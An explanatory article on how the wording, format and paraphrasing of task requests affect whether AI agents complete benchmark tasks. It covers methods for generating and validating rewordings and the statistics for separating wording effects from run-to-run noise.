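# How the wording and format of instructions affect whether AI agents complete their tasks

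## What it means for an agent to be sensitive to wording

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools or acting in an environment. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, so they can ask for the same thing in many ways. For example, a customer may type "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". An agent is sensitive to wording if its chance of completing the task depends on which phrase the customer uses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and argues that users should not have to discover "magic words" that make an agent work.

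The definition refers to a chance because an agent given the same request twice may succeed once and fail once. Researchers therefore compare success rates, meaning the share of runs that complete the task. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate on reworded requests by the success rate on the original ones and cap the result at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60%, a drop of 20 percentage points or 25% in relative terms, scores 0.75. Because of the cap, an agent that does better on the reworded requests also scores 1, the same as one that does equally well on both.

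### One request, from the customer to the grade

Suppose an agent works on a streaming service's support desk. The model first receives a system prompt (the company's standing instructions, including its rules on cancellations), a description of each tool it may use, and the task request, which is the customer's message. Only the task request comes from the user. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier robustness studies of agents varied the system's side, such as prompt templates and action interfaces, and left the user's instruction unchanged.

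The model cannot access the customer database directly. It writes a tool call to look up the customer's account, and software called the harness runs the call and adds the result to the record that the model reads next. The record now shows one active subscription and its ID number. The model asks the customer to confirm, then writes a second call to cancel that subscription. The harness runs it, which changes the database entry from active to cancelled, and the agent reports that the job is done. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that any test of "an agent" tests the model and the harness working together.

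A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks. Each has a starting environment, a request in one phrasing (the original wording) and a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. In many agent benchmarks the rule is an end-state check: a program compares the database at the end of the run with the one a correct run would produce. The agent's own account of what it did does not count. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent writes "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A support agent asked to cancel a subscription likewise fails if it cancels the wrong one or only explains how to cancel.

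*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of this type for retail and airline customer service, in which a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she wants whichever saves more money. The agent may look up any information, but to pass, it must make only one change to the database, which is to return the bottle and refund a particular credit card. Its messages must also contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The check doesn't depend on how the customer phrased the request, so it can grade any rewording of it. It is an incomplete test of good service because, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that issues the return without first asking for confirmation breaks the shop's policy and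 can still pass.

### Kinds of rewording

A rewording is any changed version of the task request that requires the same outcome. The examples below all start from "Cancel my subscription and email me the confirmation."

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Words or sentence structure | "End my plan and send the confirmation to my inbox." |
| Register or dialect | Level of formality, or the variety of the language | "hey can u cancel my subscription n email me the confirmation" |
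| Order | The sequence in which the parts appear | "Email me the confirmation once you have cancelled my subscription." |
| Format | Layout, punctuation, capitals, list style | "TO DO: (1) cancel subscription (2) email confirmation" |
| Harmless detail | Added text that changes nothing about the job | "I joined in the spring and enjoyed it. Cancel my subscription and email me the confirmation." |

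Kim and colleagues use a simulated household and paraphrase the action and the objects in an instruction separately. If the original is "put a book in sidetable", for example, "set a book in the sidetable" changes the verb, while "put a novel in the end table" changes what the agent has to look for. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) studies email assistants and varies five properties of a request's style: directness, formality, verbosity, emotion and grammaticality. Its indirect requests convey what the user wants through a hint, a stated need, uncertainty or an observation. It also converts requests into four varieties of English (Indian, Colloquial Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian) by applying documented grammatical features.

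Other rewordings deliberately combine several kinds of change. Rabanser and colleagues ask a language model to imitate real typing, with abbreviations, fragments and small errors. For example, a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower ends in "latest census pls". In a stronger setting, a request for a flight departing after 11 AM becomes a chatty paragraph in which the traveller mentions not being a morning person. This rewrite changes the vocabulary and register and adds a harmless detail. It is probably closer to what users send, but if the agent fails, nobody can tell which change caused the failure.

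An instruction's wording includes its layout, but not the layout of what tools return, which is part of the agent's environment. Rabanser and colleagues measure the effects of renamed tool parameters and altered date formats in tool responses separately from the effects of wording.

### Changes that alter the task

Chen and colleagues count two requests as the same task only if both have the same requested information or action, supporting evidence, names, numbers, dates and expected outcome. Several kinds of change look much like rewordings but alter one of these.

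Ambiguity is easy to confuse with paraphrase. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes tests that include both. Some requests merely rephrase a step, such as "the major equipment acquisition" for "place the main equipment order". Others could refer to either of two steps that are possible at that moment, and the agent should ask which one is meant before doing anything. An agent that picks one without asking has made a mistake, but it has not shown sensitivity to wording. Whether a phrase is ambiguous also depends on what else is in the environment. "End my plan" is a clear rewording if the customer has only one subscription, but it is ambiguous if the customer also pays for a device insurance plan.

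Missing information changes the task too. Yao and colleagues explain that if a request leaves out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer may answer differently on different runs, which changes the final database. They revised their instructions until they believed no ambiguity remained, running each retail task more than 40 times and checking every task with a success rate at or near zero. Even so, a later audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including ambiguous specifications, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Anthropic describes a similar fault in coding tasks, where a request asks for a script without naming a file path but the tests look for the script at one particular path.

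Adversarial text, such as instructions that an attacker plants in a web page to divert the agent, is a different problem. Rabanser and colleagues consider only natural variation and incidental faults.

It is less clear whether a hint counts as a paraphrase. Kim and colleagues treat "is the book in the sidetable yet?" as a paraphrase of the order to put it there. A person speaking to a household robot might well mean it as an order, but the robot could also reasonably take it as a question and answer "no".

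### Early findings on models that answer once

Concern about wording predates agents. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested 53 tasks, mostly classification, and varied only the format of the prompt, such as its colons, spaces, line breaks, capitals and numbering style. They used only formats that an ordinary, well-meaning user might choose. Switching between equivalent formats changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from that year, by up to 76 percentage points on the same task. In another case, LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model of the same family, had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

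Such cases were extreme. The median gap between the best and worst of ten sampled formats was 7.5 percentage points. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and training to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often did not suit another.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks using some 5,000 paraphrased instructions, on about 6.5 million instances in all. In tasks that asked for a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of one model, Flan-T5-large, by 28 percentage points but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Paraphrasing also changed how models ranked against each other. One model ranked first on a reasoning task under one instruction and ninth under another with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that evaluators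 should test models with many prompts instead of one.

Both studies tested models that read a prompt and answer once, with a program scoring the answer. Mizrahi and colleagues scored some tasks by exact string matching, and such strict grading may account for part of the effect found in this early work. The models are also several generations old. The findings established that meaning-preserving changes to a prompt can matter a great deal, but they cannot be applied directly to agents.

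### Why agents might be more sensitive, or less

Misreading has larger consequences for an agent than for a model that only answers a question, because the agent acts on the misreading and bases its next decision on the result. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two coworkers booking the same trip. One asks for a flight "departing Friday morning" and gets it. The other writes "leaving on Friday AM", and the agent fails to parse the phrase, searches the wrong date and books the wrong flight. Kim and colleagues likewise expect the effect of a misinterpreted instruction to carry through later actions and grow.

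A small effect of wording on each step can become a large effect on the whole task. If a task needs N steps and each is independently correct with probability p, the chance that all are correct is p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard example that with p at 0.99, this chance drops below one half at 69 steps. If a rewording lowers p from 0.99 to 0.98, the chance of completing a 30-step task falls from 74% to 55%. Real steps are not independent, and the dependence can lower the chance of success further, since models do less well on later steps when experimenters insert wrong outputs into their earlier history.

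But p^N describes an agent that can never repair an error, and agents can make repairs in ways that a model answering once cannot. They can look things up. When the customer writes "end my plan" and the agent opens the account, the tool returns an entry labelled "subscription", so the record now contains the company's own word. Agents can also ask the customer what "plan" means, or notice that a result looks wrong and try again. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) distinguishes errors from failed runs because a later step may offset an earlier mistake.

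*When to Intervene?* (2026) compares task completion across 727 agent runs that contained errors, though not errors caused by wording in particular. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error. They completed it in 18.0% of the runs where they recovered from only some errors, which is no better than the 20.6% where they recovered from none. Recovery may not fully explain the higher completion rate after full recovery, since an easy task may make both recovery and completion more likely.

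Whether a misread request makes the task fail depends largely on whether the agent can detect the mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* presents a small model in which a run can pick up an error, then recover or fail. In this model, long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers. That rate is low for early, hidden errors. A misread request can easily produce a hidden error. For example, cancelling the wrong subscription returns the same success message as cancelling the right one. Other misreadings are obvious immediately, such as when a search for "plan" finds nothing and the agent has to try another word.

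The design of a test also determines which of these effects can appear. Kim and colleagues assume that every instruction is clear enough to need no follow-up question, so their agents have nobody to ask, whereas τ-bench provides a simulated customer who replies. Chen and colleagues use two benchmarks that handle mistakes differently. In ToolTalk, a set of tool-using conversations, the harness restores the correct history and resets the databases before every turn, so a mistake on one turn cannot affect the next. WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, checks only the final state of the databases, and a single wrong argument in a tool call is enough to fail the task.

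## Making rewordings that leave the task unchanged

A lower success rate on reworded requests is evidence of sensitivity to wording only if the reworded requests still ask for the same thing. If some of them don't, an agent can follow the new text exactly and still fail the end-state check. Suppose a share q of the rewordings no longer match the check, and the agent fails all of those but is otherwise unaffected by wording. Its success rate falls from s to (1 − q)s, so its prompt robustness ratio is 1 − q. If one rewording in twenty is faulty, this agent scores 0.95. A rewording can also accidentally make the task easier, which raises the score.

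Writing rewordings by hand takes a long time, since a benchmark with 165 tasks and five versions of each needs 825 texts. Researchers therefore usually have a language model write them. The methods differ mostly in how carefully researchers check the results.

### One model and little checking

Rabanser and colleagues have GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, write five versions of every task request. Their protocol has four strengths of rewording, each with its own instructions and sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes a model's output more varied.

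| Strength | Temperature | Changes that GPT-4o may make |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.7 | Synonyms, level of formality, active or passive voice, small changes of structure |
| Medium | 0.8 | Reordered information, restructured sentences, a shift of perspective, mixed styles |
| Strong | 0.9 | Conversational rewrites, information left implicit, complete restructuring, personas |
| Naturalistic | 0.9 | Typos, abbreviations, uneven capitals, fragments, casual punctuation |

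Naturalistic is the default. Its instructions also encourage self-corrections and hedges, and they require every version to keep all the original information. A program then strips leftover formatting and discards any version shorter than ten characters. This removes broken output, but the protocol has no step for checking that a version means the same as the original. Rabanser and colleagues generate the versions once per benchmark and store them, so every model receives the same texts. This makes the models comparable, but a faulty text affects all of them.

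In benchmarks where a model plays the customer, Rabanser and colleagues also add a style instruction to that model's system prompt, because the model would otherwise go back to its usual style after the first message. At the strong setting, the instruction tells the model to use contractions and filler words such as "um" and "like", while still giving all the necessary information.

The study also separates wording from environment less clearly on GAIA, its second benchmark, which consists of questions that require web browsing and file handling. On GAIA, the test of environment changes also edits the question itself, for example by putting it in lowercase and adding "please" and "thank you". Some effects of format and harmless detail may therefore be counted in the environment score instead of the prompt score.

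### How a rewording changes the task by accident

An example from Rabanser and colleagues shows how rewording a task can make it easier. The original question requires an agent to identify the country the Eiffel Tower is in, then that country's capital, then the capital's population in the census. One naturalistic version opens with "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and goes on to ask about Paris, so GPT-4o did the first two steps while rephrasing the question. The correct answer is the same and the grading still works, but the agent has less to do. This hardly matters here, because any current model knows where the Eiffel Tower is, but in a harder question the same kind of mistake could remove most of the difficulty.

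The other example is the chatty flight request, which comes from the strong setting. The original traveller has "3 checked bags". In one version, the traveller has "a few bags with me" and says there are three in total. A reader of the work pointed out that this changes the request, since someone with three bags may check two and carry one on board. An agent that books two checked bags has understood the message reasonably but would fail a check that expects three. The agent could ask how many bags to check, but that helps only if the simulated customer's instructions still contain the original detail.

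The same version has smaller changes too. The original traveller "would like" to leave after 11 AM, but the reworded one wants nothing before 11. If the only affordable flight leaves at 10:30, the two requests could lead to different bookings. The original traveller also declines only insurance, while the reworded one declines "any add-ons like insurance", and an airline may well treat a checked bag as an add-on.

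Because the Paris version makes success more likely and the baggage version makes it less likely, errors like these can partly cancel out in an average. A stable success rate therefore does not prove that the rewordings were sound. A handful of printed examples is also too few to show how common such errors are.

### Checking every rewording before using it

Chen and colleagues put much more work into this in their study of email assistants. A small model, gpt-5.4-mini, rewrites each request in ten styles, two for each of the five properties they vary. Six of these styles are marked: indirect, formal, casual, verbose, emotionally charged and ungrammatical. For each marked style, the model writes six candidates at once, each using a different framing from a menu. The menu for indirect requests has twelve entries, such as expressing a wish to know something, giving the reason for needing it,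 or mentioning that somebody else asked. When the model writes only one candidate per request, it tends to reuse a stock opening, so the experiment measures the effect of one phrase instead of a style. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues prefer the candidate whose opening words have appeared least often so far.

A candidate then has to pass up to four gates. The factual gate is a simple program that rejects a text if it is empty, identical to the original, or missing any of the original's numbers. It flags missing capitalised words without rejecting the text, because a name can legitimately take another form. For the intent gate, a larger model, gpt-5.4, decides whether any correct answer to one text would also be correct for the other. The style gate checks that the text has the intended style, because a rewording that barely changes anything would make an agent look more robust than it is.

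The last check is for human-likeness, meaning whether a real person might have typed the text. Chen and colleagues skip it for verbose requests, because a long ramble around a one-line question nearly always looks artificial. For ungrammatical requests, they record the result but do not reject requests based on it, because otherwise only those with the mildest errors would pass.

The dialect versions come from a rule-based program instead of a language model. The program hides user names, addresses, times and similar details before it changes the grammar, then puts them back unchanged, so it cannot turn "three checked bags" into "three bags".

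The factual gate would probably have rejected the baggage example, because the rewording no longer contains the digit 3. The intent gate would probably have passed the Paris example, because the population of Paris is a correct answer to both questions, but two requests with the same answer can still require different work.

Four of the ten styles (direct, concise, calm and grammatical) serve as controls, in which a model rewrites the request plainly, without adding a distinctive style. If agents did as badly on these as on the indirect requests, the rewriting itself would be the likely cause. Formality has no such control, since neither a formal nor a casual register is neutral. The controls are also imperfect, as the concise rewrites lowered success on ToolTalk, where many requests were already short.

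To check the gates, two authors independently labelled the same 120 rewordings, twenty in each marked style. They agreed on intent for all 120, on style for 82.5% and on human-likeness for 80.0%. So people can apply the intent criterion consistently, at least if they helped design the study. The sample contained no dialect rewordings.

After retries, 98.6% of the rewritten questions about an email archive passed, along with 93.0% of the ToolTalk requests and 95.0% of the WorkBench ones. But only 64 of the 90 indirect requests in WorkBench passed. WorkBench tasks name a particular record to change, and an indirect request often fails to identify it. For example, an order to delete a certain email might become a remark about a cluttered inbox, leaving the agent unable to tell which email is meant. The published results for this condition still include all 90 tasks, although the paper's limitations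 section mentions reduced coverage. If the 26 rejected rewordings are among the 90, some of the measured drop comes from tasks that had changed.

### Why similarity scores miss changes of meaning

A filter that takes fewer resources uses sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual similarity score for two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 if they point the same way. Researchers can discard every rewording whose similarity to the original instruction falls below a chosen threshold.

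*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used both an embedding threshold and a model judge to filter rewordings, so the two can be compared. Its agents are robot arms in a simulator, with tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 candidate rewordings, ten in each of five styles for each of 40 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each candidate would require a competent robot to do exactly the same thing "in every situation". The embedding filter required a cosine similarity of at least 0.55. The judge rejected 115 candidates, and the embedding filter rejected 3.

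For example, the judge rejected a candidate that replaced careful placement with "drop", which is a different task for a robot holding a bowl. Its cosine similarity to the original was still 0.93, because the score reflects the whole sentence and the rest of the sentence described the same objects in the same places. Changing one word can therefore change the task without lowering the score much.

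A higher threshold would not solve this. The structural rewrites that Li and colleagues kept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.86, and the most conversational set averaged 0.81. A threshold high enough to reject the "drop" sentence would also reject a typical rewrite that changes only the sentence structure.

A strict similarity threshold would also bias the result. For the weakest of the three robot models, paraphrases less similar to the original caused larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.47 between similarity and performance. The loss did not correlate with whether a person thought the paraphrase changed the task. These figures are noisy because each paraphrase had only about eight runs, but they suggest that the threshold would mostly remove rewordings that the robot handles poorly and leave in many that change the task.

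Model judges also make mistakes, or at least disagree with people. One author reviewed 240 paraphrases used in the experiments, without seeing their type, and concluded that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. All 240 had passed the filters, including a model judge instructed to be strict. But the labels come from one person who knew the hypotheses and did not record reasons, so it isn't clear whether the judge was too lenient or the author too demanding.

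Leaving out those 78 had little effect on the main results, and every recalculated loss stayed within its original 95% interval. But in one group of tasks, where the robot cannot guess the job from the scene, the weakest model lost 55.8 percentage points on the paraphrases the author had marked as changing the task and 31.8 on the others. The faulty rewordings inflated the loss in that group but did not account for most of it.

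An automatic filter's accuracy also depends on the kind of rewording. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people check 4,452 paraphrases that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 had made of questions from a test for gender stereotypes. They then built automatic filters from grammar tags, similarity scores and fluency measures, and compared the results with the human judgments. People accepted 92.6% of the formal rewrites that passed the filters, but only 66.6% of the synonym substitutions and 42.6% of the switches between active and passive voice. When switching voice, the models often added synonyms or dropped content, and the annotators disagreed with each other more about these paraphrases.

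If no paraphrase of a question passed, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence. This adds no faulty text, but it dilutes the measured effect because some of the "reworded" items are unchanged. They tested models that answer questions, not agents, but the problem of producing sound paraphrases is the same for both.

### Equivalence defined by the end state

The methods so far compare one text with another. For an agent, we can instead define two requests as equivalent if carrying out either one should leave the environment in the same state. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, calls this an action metamorphic relation.

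The name comes from metamorphic testing, a technique for testing software when nobody knows the correct output in advance. For example, testers may not know the shortest route from A to B, but if every road is two-way, the shortest route from B to A must have the same length. They can therefore check whether a navigation program gives the same length in both directions.

In Gupta's notation, S₀ is the starting state and v is a verifier that checks the end state and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The relation is a pair of functions (φ, ψ), where φ rewrites the description and ψ specifies how the final state should change. For a rewording, the final state should usually not change. If a run on the original description ends in state S_f and a run on the rewritten one ends in S′_f, then v(S_f, S₀) must equal v(S′_f, S₀).

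One of Gupta's tasks is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. The database contains one flight at 500 and another at 300, and the verifier passes the run if the cheaper one has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. Defining equivalence by this check allows rewordings that look very different from the original, such as one that adds irrelevant remarks or one in which the user names the wrong day and then corrects it.

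But the verifier checks only what the agent did, not whether φ preserved the task. That is an assumption, and Gupta describes no separate check for it. For instance, one of the listed changes replaces a calendar date with "tomorrow", which is equivalent only if the agent can find out today's date. If it can't, the verifier will record a failure that has little to do with sensitivity to wording.

Requests that lead to the same end state can also differ in difficulty. "Book flight AA-500 for Bob" would produce the same reservation as the original request, because AA-500 happens to be the cheaper flight, but the agent would no longer have to compare prices. The Paris example has the same fault. A stricter definition would require both requests to lead to the same end state in any database, not just the one supplied. If the prices were swapped, "the cheapest flight" and "AA-500" would lead to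 different bookings, which would reveal the fault. The robot judge's "in every situation" criterion is a version of this idea, although a model estimates whether the criterion is met instead of a program testing it.

### Whether the rewordings resemble what people write

A rewording can preserve the task and still be unlike anything a customer would type. Rabanser and colleagues based their naturalistic style on a prompt describing how people type, not on a sample of real messages. Chataigner and colleagues took their paraphrase rules from linguistic research because, they explain, privacy rules make large collections of real messages hard to get. A human-likeness check can remove texts that no person would write, but it doesn't measure how often people write the ones that remain.

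*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models playing the customer with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The models behaved more uniformly and cooperatively than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went badly. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds.

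This is a problem for the naturalistic rewordings in particular. They imitate hurried typing, but the instructions for writing them require every original detail to be present, whereas real customers often supply details only when asked. Leaving details out would be more realistic, but it would also change the task, so studies meant to isolate the effect of wording have good reason to keep them in.

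The choice of model to simulate the customer also affects results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench retail tasks with both simulated customers and real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Agents did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, but better on moderately difficult ones. Simulated customers substituted least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

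That last finding is a reason for caution about machine-made dialect in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study. Their program applies every grammatical feature of a variety as densely as the documentation allows, which they call a deliberate worst case. They present the results as stress tests, not as estimates of how agents treat actual speakers.

For coding agents, rewordings can be based on records of real use. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) uses data on how developers talk to a popular chat-based assistant to turn formal bug reports into requests that a developer might type. It reports that the original public benchmarks overstate some models' abilities by more than 50% relative to baseline performance, compared with about 10–16% for an internal benchmark. Wording alone may not explain these differences. A formal bug report often includes steps for reproducing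 the fault, and a chat message may not. If the rewritten requests lack such details, the task itself has become harder.

Real use also differs from benchmarks in ways that rewording a single request can't reproduce. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions of software engineers working with coding agents. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in these people moved between asking about the code, planning, reviewing and running things, whereas a typical benchmark task involves only a fix. Three public collections of conversations showed different patterns. They conclude that no single pattern of use is realistic for everyone, and that a benchmark should specify whose use it is meant to represent. The same reasoning applies to wording. Requests full of typos may be a suitable test for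 a consumer chat service but a poor one for an agent that gets its tasks from a company's purchasing department.

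## Telling a wording effect from chance and from faulty grading

An agent may succeed less often on valid rewordings of a request even if it is not sensitive to wording. The same agent often gets different results on identical requests, so the drop may be due to chance. The grading program may also have rejected correct work.

### Variation between wordings and variation between runs

Let p_tj be the probability that the agent completes task t when it receives wording j. Run k of that wording has the outcome y_tjk, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If a researcher picks one of J wordings at random and runs it once, the probability of success is the mean of the p_tj, written p̄_t, and the variance of the outcome is p̄_t(1 − p̄_t). This variance is the sum of two parts:

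p̄_t(1 − p̄_t) = (1/J) Σ_j (p_tj − p̄_t)² + (1/J) Σ_j p_tj(1 − p_tj)

The first part measures how much the wordings differ from each other. The second is run-to-run variation, averaged over the wordings.

Suppose an agent completes a task 100%, 90% and 20% of the time under three different wordings. The mean is 0.70 and the total variance is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The three rates differ from the mean by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the variance between wordings is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.127. The variances within the wordings are 0, 0.09 and 0.16, which average about 0.083. Wording therefore accounts for about 60% of the total variance.

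Another agent might complete the task 70% of the time with each of the three wordings. Its mean and total variance are the same, but all of the variance is between runs of the same wording. Running each wording once will not reliably tell these two agents apart, because both will usually succeed with some wordings and fail with others. Even if an agent has an 80% chance of success with every wording, running five wordings once each will give a mix of successes and failures 67% of the time.

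To separate the effect of wording from chance on a given task, researchers have to run each wording several times. Even then, chance makes the observed success rates vary more than the true ones. If the true rate is 70% for every wording, rates observed over five runs have a standard deviation of √(0.21/5), or about 20 percentage points. To get an unbiased estimate of the variance due to wording, researchers can subtract the variance due to chance from the sample variance of the observed rates. With K runs per wording and an observed rate p̂ for each, the variance due to chance is estimated by the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1).

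Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model that supported it, so that the model would always pick the most probable next token. Outcomes still varied from run to run, which they attribute to small numerical differences, such as rounding that depends on how many other requests the server is handling. They warn that agents running at higher temperatures may be less consistent than the reported figures suggest.

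Outcome consistency measures run-to-run variation. It is the average over tasks of (2p̂_t − 1)², where p̂_t is the observed success rate on task t. A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and a task with an even split scores 0. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree, and the team has since corrected this. The corrected score still tends to be higher when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.33 with three runs per task and 0.20 with five.

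### Effects that average out and effects that don't

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so it matters whether a wording effect is particular to one task or common to all of them. We can write the success probability as p_tj = a_t + s_j + d_tj. Here a_t is the task's own average, s_j is the effect of a template or style that every task shares, and d_tj is how this particular text happens to suit this task. Suppose a researcher gives each of T tasks one wording in a randomly chosen style and runs it K times. If the d_tj are independent, the choice of wording and the luck of the runs give the average score a variance of

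σ_s² + σ_d²/T + σ_r²/(TK)

where the three σ² terms are the variances of the shared effect, the task-specific effect and the runs.

If every task behaved like the example with rates of 100%, 90% and 20%, and each task's wording were chosen independently, the choice of wordings would shift the average of a 26-task benchmark by about 7 percentage points (one standard deviation). With 400 tasks, the shift would fall to 1.8 points. Random variation between runs would separately shift the average by 2.5 points with 26 tasks and five runs of each, and more runs per task would reduce only this part. Neither more tasks nor more runs would reduce an effect shared by all tasks, such as a style that lowers the chance of success on each task, and therefore the average, by 10 points.

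In their format experiments, Sclar and colleagues changed one template for a whole dataset, so they measured an effect shared by all its items. Rabanser and colleagues used separate rewordings for each task, but GPT-4o wrote all of them in the naturalistic style. Their results therefore combine a shared effect of the style with effects specific to each rewording. Averaging over 26 tasks smooths out the specific effects and leaves the effect of the style as GPT-4o writes it. Casual typing imitated by another model might give a different result, and adding more tasks reworded by GPT-4o would not reveal that.

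### Testing the prompt robustness ratio

The prompt robustness ratio, min(Acc_para/Acc_0, 1), compares the average success rates on reworded and original requests, so gains and losses on individual tasks cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it had completed and complete five it had failed, the ratio is 1, even though the rewording changed ten outcomes.

Capping the ratio at 1 biases it downward. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every run, whatever the wording, and a researcher runs 26 tasks five times in each condition. Each success rate then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/130), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the uncapped ratio of the two rates has a standard error of about 0.06. The ratio would exceed 1 by chance half the time, and the cap would lower those results to 1 while leaving results below 1 unchanged. For a roughly normal error with standard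 deviation σ, the average capped ratio is 1 − σ/√(2π), which is about 0.975 here. If 15 agents like this one took the test, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.89, and a reader might conclude that the agent with that ratio was particularly sensitive to wording.

This calculation treats all runs as independent with the same chance of success. Real agents complete some tasks every time and others never, and those tasks add no run-to-run noise. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. These figures fit 62 successes in 78 runs, three for each of the 26 tasks, with mixed outcomes on only five tasks, although the published protocol specifies five runs per task. With three runs per task, each mixed task adds about 1 to the estimated variance of the total. The standard error of the 62 successes is about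 √5, or 2.2, compared with 3.6 if all runs were independent. The standard error of the ratio falls from about 0.08 to 0.05.

The same reasoning applies to a ratio below 1. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 60.3% and a ratio of 0.872, which fits 47 successes on the original wording and 41 on the rewordings. Six tasks gave mixed outcomes. If the reworded runs were equally noisy, the difference of six successes has a standard error of √12, or about 3.5. An agent with no sensitivity to wording would do at least this much worse on the rewordings about 4% of the time. Among 15 such agents, there is nearly an even chance that at least one would. The result is compatible with a real wording effect but does not establish one.

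The cap lowers the ratio more for weak agents, because the same amount of noise is larger relative to a small number of successes. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 20.5%, or 16 of 78 runs, and seven tasks appear to have had mixed outcomes. The ratio's standard error is then about 0.23, and an equally weak agent with no sensitivity to wording would average about 0.91. This bias could make stronger models look more robust than weaker ones even if wording affected neither. Claude 3 Haiku's reported ratio is exactly 1.000, so the cap may be hiding a gain.

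The published charts have error bars of one standard error on each side. If the estimates are normally distributed, such a bar contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time, so a small gap between two bars is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Measures that keep wordings separate

Other summaries keep more of the information that an average loses. The table compares these summaries for the agent whose success depends on the wording and the agent that always has a 70% chance of success.

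| Measure | Wordings at 100%, 90% and 20% | All three wordings at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| Variance between wordings | 0.127 | 0 |
| Success on the worst wording | 20% | 70% |
| Three successes in three runs of one randomly chosen wording | 58% | 34% |
| Success with each of the three wordings, one run each | 18% | 34% |

The worst-wording rate is easy to interpret, since it is the success rate for a customer who happens to use the worst wording. But estimates from few runs are too low on average. If all three wordings have a true rate of 70% and each gets five runs, the lowest of the three observed rates averages only 53%. The bias grows with the number of wordings, because there are more chances for one to score low by luck. One solution is to identify the worst wording using half of the runs and measure its success rate on the other half.

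The last two rows are versions of pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs. Yao and colleagues introduced this measure with τ-bench to show how often an agent would correctly serve many customers with the same problem. Comparing the two rows separates the effect of wording from chance. An agent that isn't sensitive to wording does equally well whether three customers all use the same phrase or each use their own. The sensitive agent often succeeds three times in a row with a repeated phrase, but rarely with three different ones. A pass^k computed from repeated runs of the original wording therefore overstates how consistently such an agent would serve real customers.

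Researchers can also compare how often two runs have different outcomes. Going by the GPT-5.5 figures, two runs of the same request differ on about 13% of tasks. If one run on the original wording and one on a rewording also differ on 13% of tasks, there is no sign of a wording effect, even if several tasks switched from success to failure.

### Paired tests

A paired test compares each task with itself, which removes the differences in difficulty between tasks. If there is one run per condition, the usual choice is the exact McNemar test. It counts the b tasks that succeed only with the original wording and the c tasks that succeed only with the rewording. It ignores the tasks with the same outcome in both. If wording has no effect, each of the b + c changed tasks is equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least this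 uneven:

p = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{min(b,c)} C(b+c, i) (1/2)^(b+c), with a maximum of 1

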